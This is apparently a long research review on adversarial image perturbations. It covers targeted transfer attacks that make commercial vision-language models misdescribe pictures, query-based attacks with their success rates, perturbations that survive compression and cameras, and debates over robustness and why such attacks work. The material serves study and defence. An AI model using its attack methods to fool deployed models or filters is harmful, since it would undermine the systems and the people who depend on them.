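The hardest current test of targeted transfer is against commercial vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. The attacker has neither the model's weights nor its scores. Such a model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker tries to make it describe a picture of one scene as if it showed another. Companies can run these models on images that no employee opens.

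*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) computes the perturbation on three public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The method alters the source picture until its numbers resemble those of a target picture. It weakens the finest detail in the gradient before each step to avoid fitting the perturbation too closely to these three encoders. The commercial model then describes both pictures, and a second language model scores how similar the descriptions are, with a score above 0.5 counting as a success. The table gives success rates with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

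| Attack | Encoders in the search | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 1 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues' attack | 1 | 6% | 23% | 14% |
| Yuan and colleagues' attack | 3 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |

As in 2016, using several models in the search worked much better than using one. Letting the commercial models reason before they answered changed the results by less than four percentage points, which suggests that the damage happens when the model first encodes the image.

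Perturbation size also matters a great deal. On 100 pairs of pictures, Yuan and colleagues' average success rate against the three commercial models rose from 4% at a budget of 4/255 to 28.3% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. The 2016 results for single networks, by contrast, stayed flat as size increased. The extra size seems to have become useful because the direction was better, as the four-pixel example would suggest.

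Success rates vary widely between papers, so a rate from any one paper needs caution. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), the source of M-Attack, reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with the same budget of 16/255. The drop to between 23% and 49% a year later may reflect better models, a stricter measure of success, or both.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report the highest recent success rates. They cover parts of the picture, see how an open model's description changes, and concentrate the perturbation on the parts that affect the description most. Their attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on a commercial model without querying it beforehand, and up to 97% when they first studied that model's answers. They kept the signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a distortion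 of less than about 8 levels out of 255. In their tests, an older method, FOA-Attack, succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 20% of the time, compared with 49.2% in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Comparing budgets within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing attacks across papers.

Two other studies found much lower rates. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) tests whether perturbing images of school exercises could prevent cheating with AI. The perturbation is meant to make the model give a particular answer while students can still read the exercise. With a budget of 16/255, the best configurations produced the chosen answer only 8.7% of the time on average across five GPT models. Making a perturbation larger also doesn't help if the model doesn't respond to its direction. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted success generally rose with the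 budget, but for one model, Phi-3.5-Vision, it stayed at around 2% for every budget tested.

### Fewer queries at a larger budget

An attacker who can query the model doesn't need a substitute model. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) assume in *Square Attack* that the attacker sees the model's score for each label. The L∞ version of their attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, starts by covering the image with vertical stripes of random colour, each shifting the pixel values up or down by the full budget. It then tries random squares, which shrink as the search goes on.

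The researchers ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images at two perturbation budgets, with at most 10,000 queries per image. They describe perturbations of 12.75/255 as visible and those of 4/255 as imperceptible.

| Network | Average queries at 12.75/255 | Average queries at 4/255 | Failures at 12.75/255 | Failures at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31 | 424 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
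| Inception v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The attack needed between five and fourteen times as many queries on average at the smaller budget. The averages leave out images on which the attack failed, so the real difference for Inception v3 is larger. On VGG-16 at the larger budget, the median number of queries was 1, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks.

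A targeted attack needs far more queries. With a random target label and a budget of 12.75/255, the attack on Inception v3 succeeded on every image but needed 4,584 queries on average, about 23 times as many as the untargeted attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to change the loss to get this result. If the loss compares the target label only with the current top-scoring label, the top-scoring label keeps changing, and they suspect that successive changes to the image then cancel each other. A loss that includes all the labels avoids this.

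Queries cost the attacker money and risk detection. If a service blocks an account after 300 queries, the average attack on ResNet-50 fits within the limit at a perturbation budget of 12.75/255 but not at 4/255. An attacker who doesn't care how the image looks would choose the larger budget.

### Compression, resizing and cameras

Images often pass through other software before they reach the classifier, and each stage can weaken a perturbation. A larger perturbation may make up for this, depending on its pattern.

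Some software halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of two by two pixels. If the attacker raises every value by 8 levels, the smaller image keeps the full change. If the attacker instead raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 levels in a checkerboard pattern, the changes cancel, as they would at 80 levels. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel at random by 8 levels, the typical change in the smaller image is 4 levels, and doubling the perturbation to 16 levels restores it to 8.

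JPEG compression also treats fine and coarse patterns differently. It splits the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step is 16 and a pattern in an already compressed photograph has a strength of 32. If the attacker raises it to 39, compression rounds it back to 32 and removes the change, but if he raises it to 41, compression rounds it up to 48 and enlarges the change. To survive, a change in a pattern's strength has to exceed half a step. A faint change to the pixels can do this if it covers the whole block, since raising all 64 pixels by two levels adds 16 to the strength of the flattest pattern. JPEG normally uses larger steps for fine patterns, so changes to them have to be larger to survive.

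The ad-blocker tests show that a perturbation can survive such processing without being large. The page detector shrank each screenshot from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 416 by 416 before analyzing it. The publisher's nearly transparent mask still worked, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it also worked in the Chrome browser when the user scrolled or changed the size of the visible area. They had computed the mask for many screenshots at once, a method they adapted from research on physical objects. The attacker gets this reliability by searching longer rather than by making a larger change.

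A camera adds variation that the attacker can't control. In the four-pixel example, suppose that between 60% and 100% of a pattern's contrast reaches the classifier, depending on the light. To succeed in any light, the attacker has to move each pixel by 0.167 instead of 0.1. Blur and changes of angle can also alter the direction of the perturbation, so the attacker may need a larger perturbation, a different pattern, or both. The stripes in the Florida study avoid much of this problem because they remain recognizable as stripes from different distances.

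### Size as something the attacker spends

If the attacker knows the model, the file arrives unaltered and nobody looks at it, the size of the perturbation hardly matters to him. He can find a small one quickly, since even in 2016 no search with the Carlini and Wagner attack took more than a few minutes per image, and a large one has no disadvantage for him. He doesn't need to start from a photograph either. The same attack made a classifier label an all-black image as each of the ten digits, although a person couldn't recognise any digit in the results.

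A larger perturbation helps an attacker who lacks access to the model or can't be sure what image will reach it. It can let him use a poorer substitute model, send fewer queries, or succeed in bad light. Unlike the spammer, who minimises his changes, he would enlarge the perturbation until the pixel values reached black or white.

Something other than the risk of being noticed has to limit how much the attacker changes the image. An ad network's advertisement must still sell, and students must still be able to read the text of a protected exercise. Someone who wants a wrong label in an index that nobody checks may have no such limit, and could submit an unrelated picture instead.

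This affects how much a defender gains from a model that resists small perturbations. Suppose a new defence halved the effect of every perturbation on the commercial vision-language models, so that a budget of 16/255 worked only as well as 8/255 did in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The success rate at 16/255 would fall from 60% to about 28%. An attacker whose pictures nobody sees could double his budget to 32/255 and return the rate to 60%. The ad network might not be able to do the same, because its customers would see the difference.

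## Does resistance to small perturbations carry over to other changes?

A model that resists changes of 8/255 is of little use to a defender if an attacker can rotate the picture or stick a patch on it instead. The case for testing with a fixed small budget therefore depends on whether models that pass also resist changes outside that budget. If they do, the test is an easy substitute for many others. If they don't, the score measures resistance to only one narrow kind of change.

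Raw accuracies are a poor guide to carry-over, because some changes are harder to resist than others. It is more informative to compare three networks: an undefended one, one trained on small perturbations, and a specialist trained on the new change itself. If A is a network's accuracy under the new change, then

carry-over = (A small-perturbation − A undefended) / (A specialist − A undefended)

A value of 0 means training on small perturbations didn't help, and 1 means it helped as much as training on the new change would have. Most of the experiments that allow this comparison date from 2019, and their networks are small by today's standards.

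### From one norm to another

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ perturbations of 0.3. Their attack, EAD, adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini and Wagner attack, so it tends to make large changes to a few pixels. They computed perturbations on three undefended networks, then tried them on the defended one. The table gives results for random target labels on 1,000 digits, where κ is the confidence margin.

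| Attack | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 68.5% | 188 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 50 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

EAD succeeded more often than projected gradient descent while using perturbations of at most half the L1 size, so L∞ training had left the network vulnerable to concentrated changes. This doesn't contradict the claim made for the network, since every attack in the table exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.3. The perturbations are also large, as an L2 size of 7.7 approaches the distance at which one digit can become another.

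Raising the perturbation limit used in training didn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a limit of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, even on unaltered digits. That is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network probably labeled every image a 1.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues made a broader comparison on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained networks on L∞ or L2 perturbations and attacked them with six other kinds of change: L1 perturbations, warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and patterns resembling fog, snow and coarse texture. For each attack, they searched for the version, such as an arrangement of snowflakes, most likely to make the network choose a random wrong label. The scores are averaged over six strengths of each attack, and a score of 100 means the network was as accurate as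 the best networks trained on that attack.

| L∞ training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the score against unseen attacks, a carry-over of about a third. The phrase "little robustness to unforeseen attacks" in the paper's abstract understates the results in its table. But the table also shows that the L∞ score alone can mislead, because the network trained at 16/255 has a higher L∞ score than the one trained at 4/255 but does worse against unseen attacks.

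L2 training did better, with a score of 50.7, though it hardly helped against fog. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9.

### Rotations, warps and colours

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, trying 775 combinations on each image. Accuracy on undefended networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. This attack requires only the model's outputs. A gradient-based search was less effective because the loss has many local maxima across rotations and shifts.

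Engstrom and colleagues concluded that resistance to pixel changes and resistance to rotations are largely independent. Their best ImageNet defence against rotations and shifts reached 56% accuracy on images attacked in those ways.

The figures for the carry-over formula come from two 2019 studies. Both trained CIFAR-10 networks on L∞ perturbations of 8/255 and then attacked them in other ways. The other attacks included warping, which moves the contents of each pixel a short distance, and a colour attack, which applies the same function to every pixel.

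| Change | Study | Undefended | Trained on L∞ | Specialist | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Laidlaw and Feizi | 3.0% | 50.6% | 45.8% | 1.11 |
| Warping | Laidlaw and Feizi | 0.9% | 16.0% | 26.2% | 0.60 |
| Warping | Jordan and colleagues | 1.8% | 14.0% | 23.9% | 0.55 |
| Rotation up to 7.5° and shifts up to 3.2 pixels | Jordan and colleagues | 56.0% | 58.9% | 70.3% | 0.20 |

(The specialist in the last row had also trained on L∞ perturbations.)

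Resistance to small perturbations carries over best to changes in colour. The network trained on small perturbations did better against a colour attack than the one trained on that attack. In another version of the attack, each red, green or blue value could change by up to 0.1, about three times the limit used in training. The L∞-trained network still labelled 74.9% of images correctly, compared with 5.9% for the undefended one. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that the two kinds of change are related because both alter pixels in place, while warping moves features from one pixel to another. Resistance carried over only slightly to rotations and shifts, which also move features.

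Resistance carries over much less from warping to small perturbations than from small perturbations to warping. The network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on warping classified only 0.5% of images correctly under L∞ perturbations. If a defender can train on only one kind of change, small perturbations look like a better choice than warping.

An attacker can also combine changes. Colour, warping and L∞ perturbations together cut the L∞-trained network's accuracy to 2.2%. A network trained with TRADES did better against each change separately, with 59.2% accuracy under the colour attack and 26.6% under warping, but the combination reduced its accuracy to 5.7%.

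Training on several changes at once has had mixed results. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the best defence against any one attack is training on that attack alone. However, their network trained on both L∞ perturbations and warping scored 24.3% against warping, slightly more than the network trained on warping alone, and lost only 1.4 points against L∞ perturbations. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, training on both raised accuracy under L∞ perturbations from 30.6% to 35.4%, but adding the colour attack to the training lowered it to 7.3%.

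### Patches and natural corruptions

Gilmer and colleagues had already made the MNIST network fail by drawing a single line across the digits. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied visible additions to photographs, including semi-transparent geometric masks and pasted objects. Six people labelled masked photographs from ten classes and stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest masks. Most of the networks in the same test became much less accurate under the lightest masks.

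One network in that test did much better because Zimmerli and colleagues had trained it further on masked images. Networks trained this way also resisted masks of a different structure, but not masks in new colours. So even training on visible changes can protect a network against only some of them.

Noise, blur, bad weather and compression differ from adversarial perturbations because nobody chooses them to cause a mistake. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy under many natural changes rises almost linearly with accuracy on ordinary images, while L∞ robustness does not follow this pattern. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy may therefore start at a disadvantage in fog or rain, however well it resists small perturbations. This is hard to reconcile with Gilmer et al., who expected progress on noise and on small perturbations to go together.

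Training without adversarial examples can also improve resistance to unseen attacks. In tests by Kang and colleagues, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised one network's unseen-attack score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. L∞ adversarial training at 4/255 raised the score more but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost three points.

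### When people see a new label and the model keeps the old one

A model can also be too resistant, because a robust model keeps the same prediction under changes within its perturbation limit, and some of those changes alter what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

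The researchers' program searched, for each of 100 digits, for an image of a different digit that nearly matched it after a slight rotation or shift. It then changed the original towards that image within the perturbation limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people helped label the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of those who saw it chose the same new label.

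| L∞ budget | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the tested models came with a sound proof that it keeps the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the automated alterations at 0.4, the model gave the original label for 96% of the images but agreed with people's labels for only 63%. On the handmade alterations, it agreed with people's labels for 12%.

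When an automated alteration of size 0.3 changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network gave the same new label 33% of the time, and the network trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 never did. These percentages come from only dozens of images, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended one.

The insensitivity to real changes also extended beyond the perturbation size used in training, although the resistance to attacks did not. A network trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended one at detecting real changes of 0.3 or more, while a network trained at 0.3 had little resistance to ordinary attacks at 0.4.

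MNIST digits are so uniform that a network can pass the usual test by relying on superficial clues. The number of bright pixels, for example, has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, and perturbations of 0.4 don't destroy that clue.

### The largest sensible budget

For any image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class:

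ε*(x) = smallest ‖δ‖ for which people give x + δ a different label

A classifier that always agreed with people would fail the test on an image x at any budget of ε*(x) or more. The handmade MNIST results imply that such a classifier could score at most about 74% at a budget of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. The network that Sharma and Chen retrained scored 91% at 0.3, and the certified model scored at least 87% at 0.4, so both must be keeping the old label on some images where people would change it. A sensible budget for MNIST is therefore below 0.3, the value that researchers have used for years.

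The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 is large enough that an attack can make an image no longer fit its label. Of the 10,000 test images, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels after an attack on their best model. About two-fifths of these clearly showed a different class, and the rest showed nothing recognisable. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three team members and GPT-4 made these judgements, so the count is rough. It may also be too low, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

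Larger perturbation budgets are harder to justify because they can allow changes to what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a perturbation of 32/255 was enough to turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, although some researchers had tried to train models to resist perturbations of that size. They also cite an ImageNet example in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The standard ImageNet budget is 4/255, a quarter of that size.

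L2 budgets can also allow changes that remove a small object entirely. Suppose a distant bird fills 7 by 7 pixels of a photograph and differs from the sky by 0.2 in each colour channel. Painting it out has an L2 size of about 2.4, which is within the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. The test would therefore still count "bird" as the correct label, even though the bird is gone.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

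### Larger models and larger training sets

All the adversarially trained networks in the carry-over table date from 2019. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more recent results for 40 pretrained networks. The researchers trained these networks further on six small image collections, using L∞ perturbations of 4/255, then tested each network on unaltered images, on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and on 11 common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow.

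| Size of network | Mean accuracy of the top-ranked network across all tests | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 million parameters | 53% | 0.61 |
| 25–30 million | 55% | 0.68 |
| 80–90 million | 66% | 0.85 |

A correlation near 1 means that networks which do well on one test also do well on the others. Among larger networks, a score under one kind of change is therefore a better predictor of scores under the rest, as a supporter of the fixed test would hope. On two of the six collections, the best networks stayed above 80% in every test. But one network can beat another on every test while both do badly on some, so the correlation doesn't show that the gap between scores on different tests has closed. The tests also leave out rotations, colour attacks and patches.

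Zimmerli and colleagues cover those visible changes better, with 36 models and training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Across masks, pasted objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style, they fitted the average share of correctly labelled images that a change turns into errors:

attack success (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives a rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest, a drop of about 13 points for an 18,000-fold increase in data. A tenfold increase in model size is associated with about the same improvement, but larger models also tend to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not match it, so the choice of images seems to matter as well as their number.

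These 36 models had no special training on small perturbations. Their results show that scale helps against visible changes, but they don't show that resistance to small perturbations is the reason.

Other recent work mostly tests resistance to small perturbations rather than to other changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that image encoders with large-scale adversarial training resist L∞ perturbations of 4/255, the kind of change they were trained on, better than standard encoders do. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that giving a vision-language model more computation when it answers helps less against image attacks, and argues that the extra computation helps more when the model is already robust. If so, adversarial training could have benefits that a test of the image classifier alone would not show.

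### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence supports a limited version of the fixed test. Training on a small L∞ budget helps a good deal against other changes that alter pixels in place, less against warps and very little against rotations. A higher score is no longer an improvement once the budget is large enough to change what people see. We don't yet know whether resistance carries over better at larger scale, because only the small models in these studies were trained on small perturbations.

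To find out, researchers could train one network design at several sizes, up to a billion parameters or more, on the same images and with L∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They would attack every network with patches, rotations, colour changes and fog, searching for the worst case of each, and train specialist networks to measure the last term of the carry-over formula. People would label the altered images to determine the greatest strength at which each attack is still fair.

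A comparison of networks should test each attack at several strengths, because *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that one model's advantage can disappear when a change becomes only slightly stronger. The networks should also have similar accuracy on unaltered images, since differences in that accuracy could otherwise account for much of the difference under natural corruptions.

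The main obstacle is computation, which *Generalist++* (2025) notes still limits adversarial training on large image collections. If carry-over rose steadily with model size, testing with small perturbations would become more useful for larger models. If it stayed near a third, defenders would need separate tests for the changes they expect to face.

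## Why such small perturbations are enough

Why small perturbations fool a network may affect whether training on them also protects against other changes. It also determines what perturbation size measures when nobody sees the image and nobody is attacking. Perhaps a network recognises a cat by different signs from the ones people use, and a small change can reverse those signs. The size of the smallest successful perturbation would then help to measure how far the network departs from human vision. But perhaps any classifier with thousands of inputs, or with a few ordinary mistakes, gets some inputs wrong close to most images. In that case, the size is much less informative about the network.

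We can check explanations of the second kind against human perception. People look at the same pixels and also make mistakes, but small perturbations affect their judgments only slightly.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite in 2014: networks behave too much like linear classifiers, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have an average absolute value of a. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that helps him, the score moves by

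ε × n × a

The L∞ size of the perturbation is ε regardless of the number of inputs. The table uses a step of 1/255 and an average weight of 0.01. The last column gives the typical result when the signs are random and all the weights have the same magnitude.

| Number of inputs | Change in score, every sign helpful | Change in score, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 0.031 | 0.0011 |
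| 150,528 (224 by 224 colour image) | 5.9 | 0.015 |

On the larger image, the smallest step in an 8-bit file moves the score by 5.9, which is enough to overturn one label's 99% to 1% lead over another.

In support of this account, Goodfellow and colleagues note that plain linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and that the fast gradient sign method fools deep networks even though it treats them as linear. Designers also choose network components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training image. When they trained a larger maxout network on one-step adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without them.

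But a large number of inputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Suppose someone enlarges an MNIST digit to a 224 by 224 colour image, so that each of the 784 values becomes 192 identical copies. If they also divide each old weight equally among the copies, the classifier gives the same scores as before. Its average weight is 192 times smaller, so a step of 1/255 still moves the score by only 0.031. The formula therefore does not explain why trained networks have weights that let small changes add up.

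*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises two further objections. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The linear account also does not easily explain why iterative attacks find smaller perturbations than the one-step method.

### When a few mistakes are close to everything

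A second explanation starts from ordinary error. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. An attacker can move a point any distance along its sphere without changing the correct label.

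In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were therefore very rare, yet close to almost every point on the sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the same kind of network.

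Gilmer and colleagues proved that this must happen to any classifier with a small error rate on the sphere. The arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the other points is a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A cap that covers just 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions reaches to within about 0.1 of the equator, so most points are near it. The average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than

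Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used for certified radii. With an accuracy of 99%, this is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. Doubling the distance in 500 dimensions would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to fewer than 2 in a million. The three network designs that the group tested came close to the bound, although one had 29 million parameters and another was very simple.

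The group's own check on MNIST suggests that photographs aren't like spheres, for which small perturbations follow from the test error and give no further information about a network. The group constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. No known classifier makes exactly the imaginary errors, but the comparison shows that a 1% error rate doesn't force the errors to be as close as 1.3.

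Adversarial training also suggests that the sphere bound doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in photographs. On the spheres, a classifier can move its errors much further from typical inputs only by making fewer of them, whereas on photographs, adversarial training moves errors further away but usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

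### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Neither account explains why a trained network's errors lie in particular directions. Ilyas and colleagues propose that these directions come from the data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it.

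They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and remains useful under attack if

average of [ smallest y × f(x + δ) with δ within the budget ] > 0

Suppose two features both have an average of 0.5 on ordinary images, where a positive average points to the right label. If an attacker can lower the first by 0.2, its average falls to 0.3 and it still points to the right label. If the attacker can lower the second by 0.9, its average falls to −0.4 and it points to the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the second non-robust.

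Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to the next one.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier return the target. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
4. Relabel the image with the target, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
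5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong. If the perturbations were meaningless and specific to the first classifier, the second classifier should learn nothing useful about real cats. The table shows the second classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

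| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes that were combined into the nine groups. The last row is the most striking for CIFAR-10, because a network that relied on the visible objects would learn to give every dog the next label and would do worse than guessing. But the new classifier gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next label 16.2% of the time.

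Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they rebuilt each training image so that it kept the features used by an adversarially trained network, while any other features no longer predicted the label. With ordinary training, changing only the images in this way raised the network's robust accuracy from 4% to 48% at an L2 budget of 0.25.

On this view, perturbations transfer between separately trained networks because the networks learn many of the same fragile patterns. A perturbation that reverses those patterns in one network therefore tends to reverse them in others.

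### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some of the new classifier's accuracy may come from features that survive an attack, which would be less surprising. Goh (2019) observed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation towards "cat" can add a faint trace of these features. He attributed at least 23.5 of the roughly 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version to such traces. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the 43.7% accuracy in the next-class version, because there the visible object should outweigh a faint trace.

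Nakkiran (2019) posed a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He computed targeted perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still predict the correct label. Each step of the attack lowers both the attacked network's loss for the target class and the other networks' average loss for the correct label. He then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10, limiting the perturbations to an L∞ norm of 8/255.

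| Result | Ordinary targeted attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New classifier's accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New classifier's accuracy on next-class labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but contained nothing another network could use. They were specific to one set of weights, which is what Ilyas and colleagues meant by bugs. The ordinary attack also worked less well here than in the original experiment, since the new classifier learned the wrong labels more often than the correct ones. How much a network can learn from a perturbation therefore depends on the attack and the budget.

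Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. But after a deep network was trained to fit nearly all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early produced a robust classifier.

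Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They replied that they had never claimed that fragile patterns cause every adversarial example, and that the patterns would remain even if the bugs were removed. They also thought his results supported their account of transfer, because the perturbations he had designed not to transfer to other networks were also the ones from which a new classifier learned nothing useful.

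Perturbation size alone cannot show whether a successful attack reversed a real pattern in the data or exploited a flaw in one network, since Nakkiran's perturbations and the ordinary ones both fit within 8/255. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to test the perturbation on other networks or train on it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls examples that do not directly use fragile features "adversarial bugs".

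### Features that people can recognise

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that networks often learn the fragile patterns together with larger patterns that people understand, so a detail that looks meaningless by itself may be part of something recognisable.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) made some of these larger patterns visible. A perturbation computed on one network usually looks like static. The researchers suspected that most of this static differs from network to network, and that each network contributes only part of a recognisable feature. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten slightly noisy copies, computed an untargeted perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged all 2,700 perturbations.

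The averaged perturbations often resembled a negative of the original object. For instance, a perturbation computed from a photograph of a shark showed the shark's outline. When people saw only the perturbations, with the contrast raised, they chose the right class from a list of 20 for 80.7% of them, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A network that wasn't used to compute the perturbations correctly classified 56% of the averaged ones and 5.5% of those from a single network.

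These features also account for much of the drop in accuracy. Averaged perturbations from one attack, which changed every value by 0.02 (about 5/255), cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Across three attacks, applying only the part of the perturbation that covered the object cut accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while applying only the part that covered the background left it between 61% and 69%, although the background was larger.

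In targeted attacks, the averaged perturbations added features of the target class. A hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stripes. For unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, each network changed the image differently, so the features tended to cancel out in the average.

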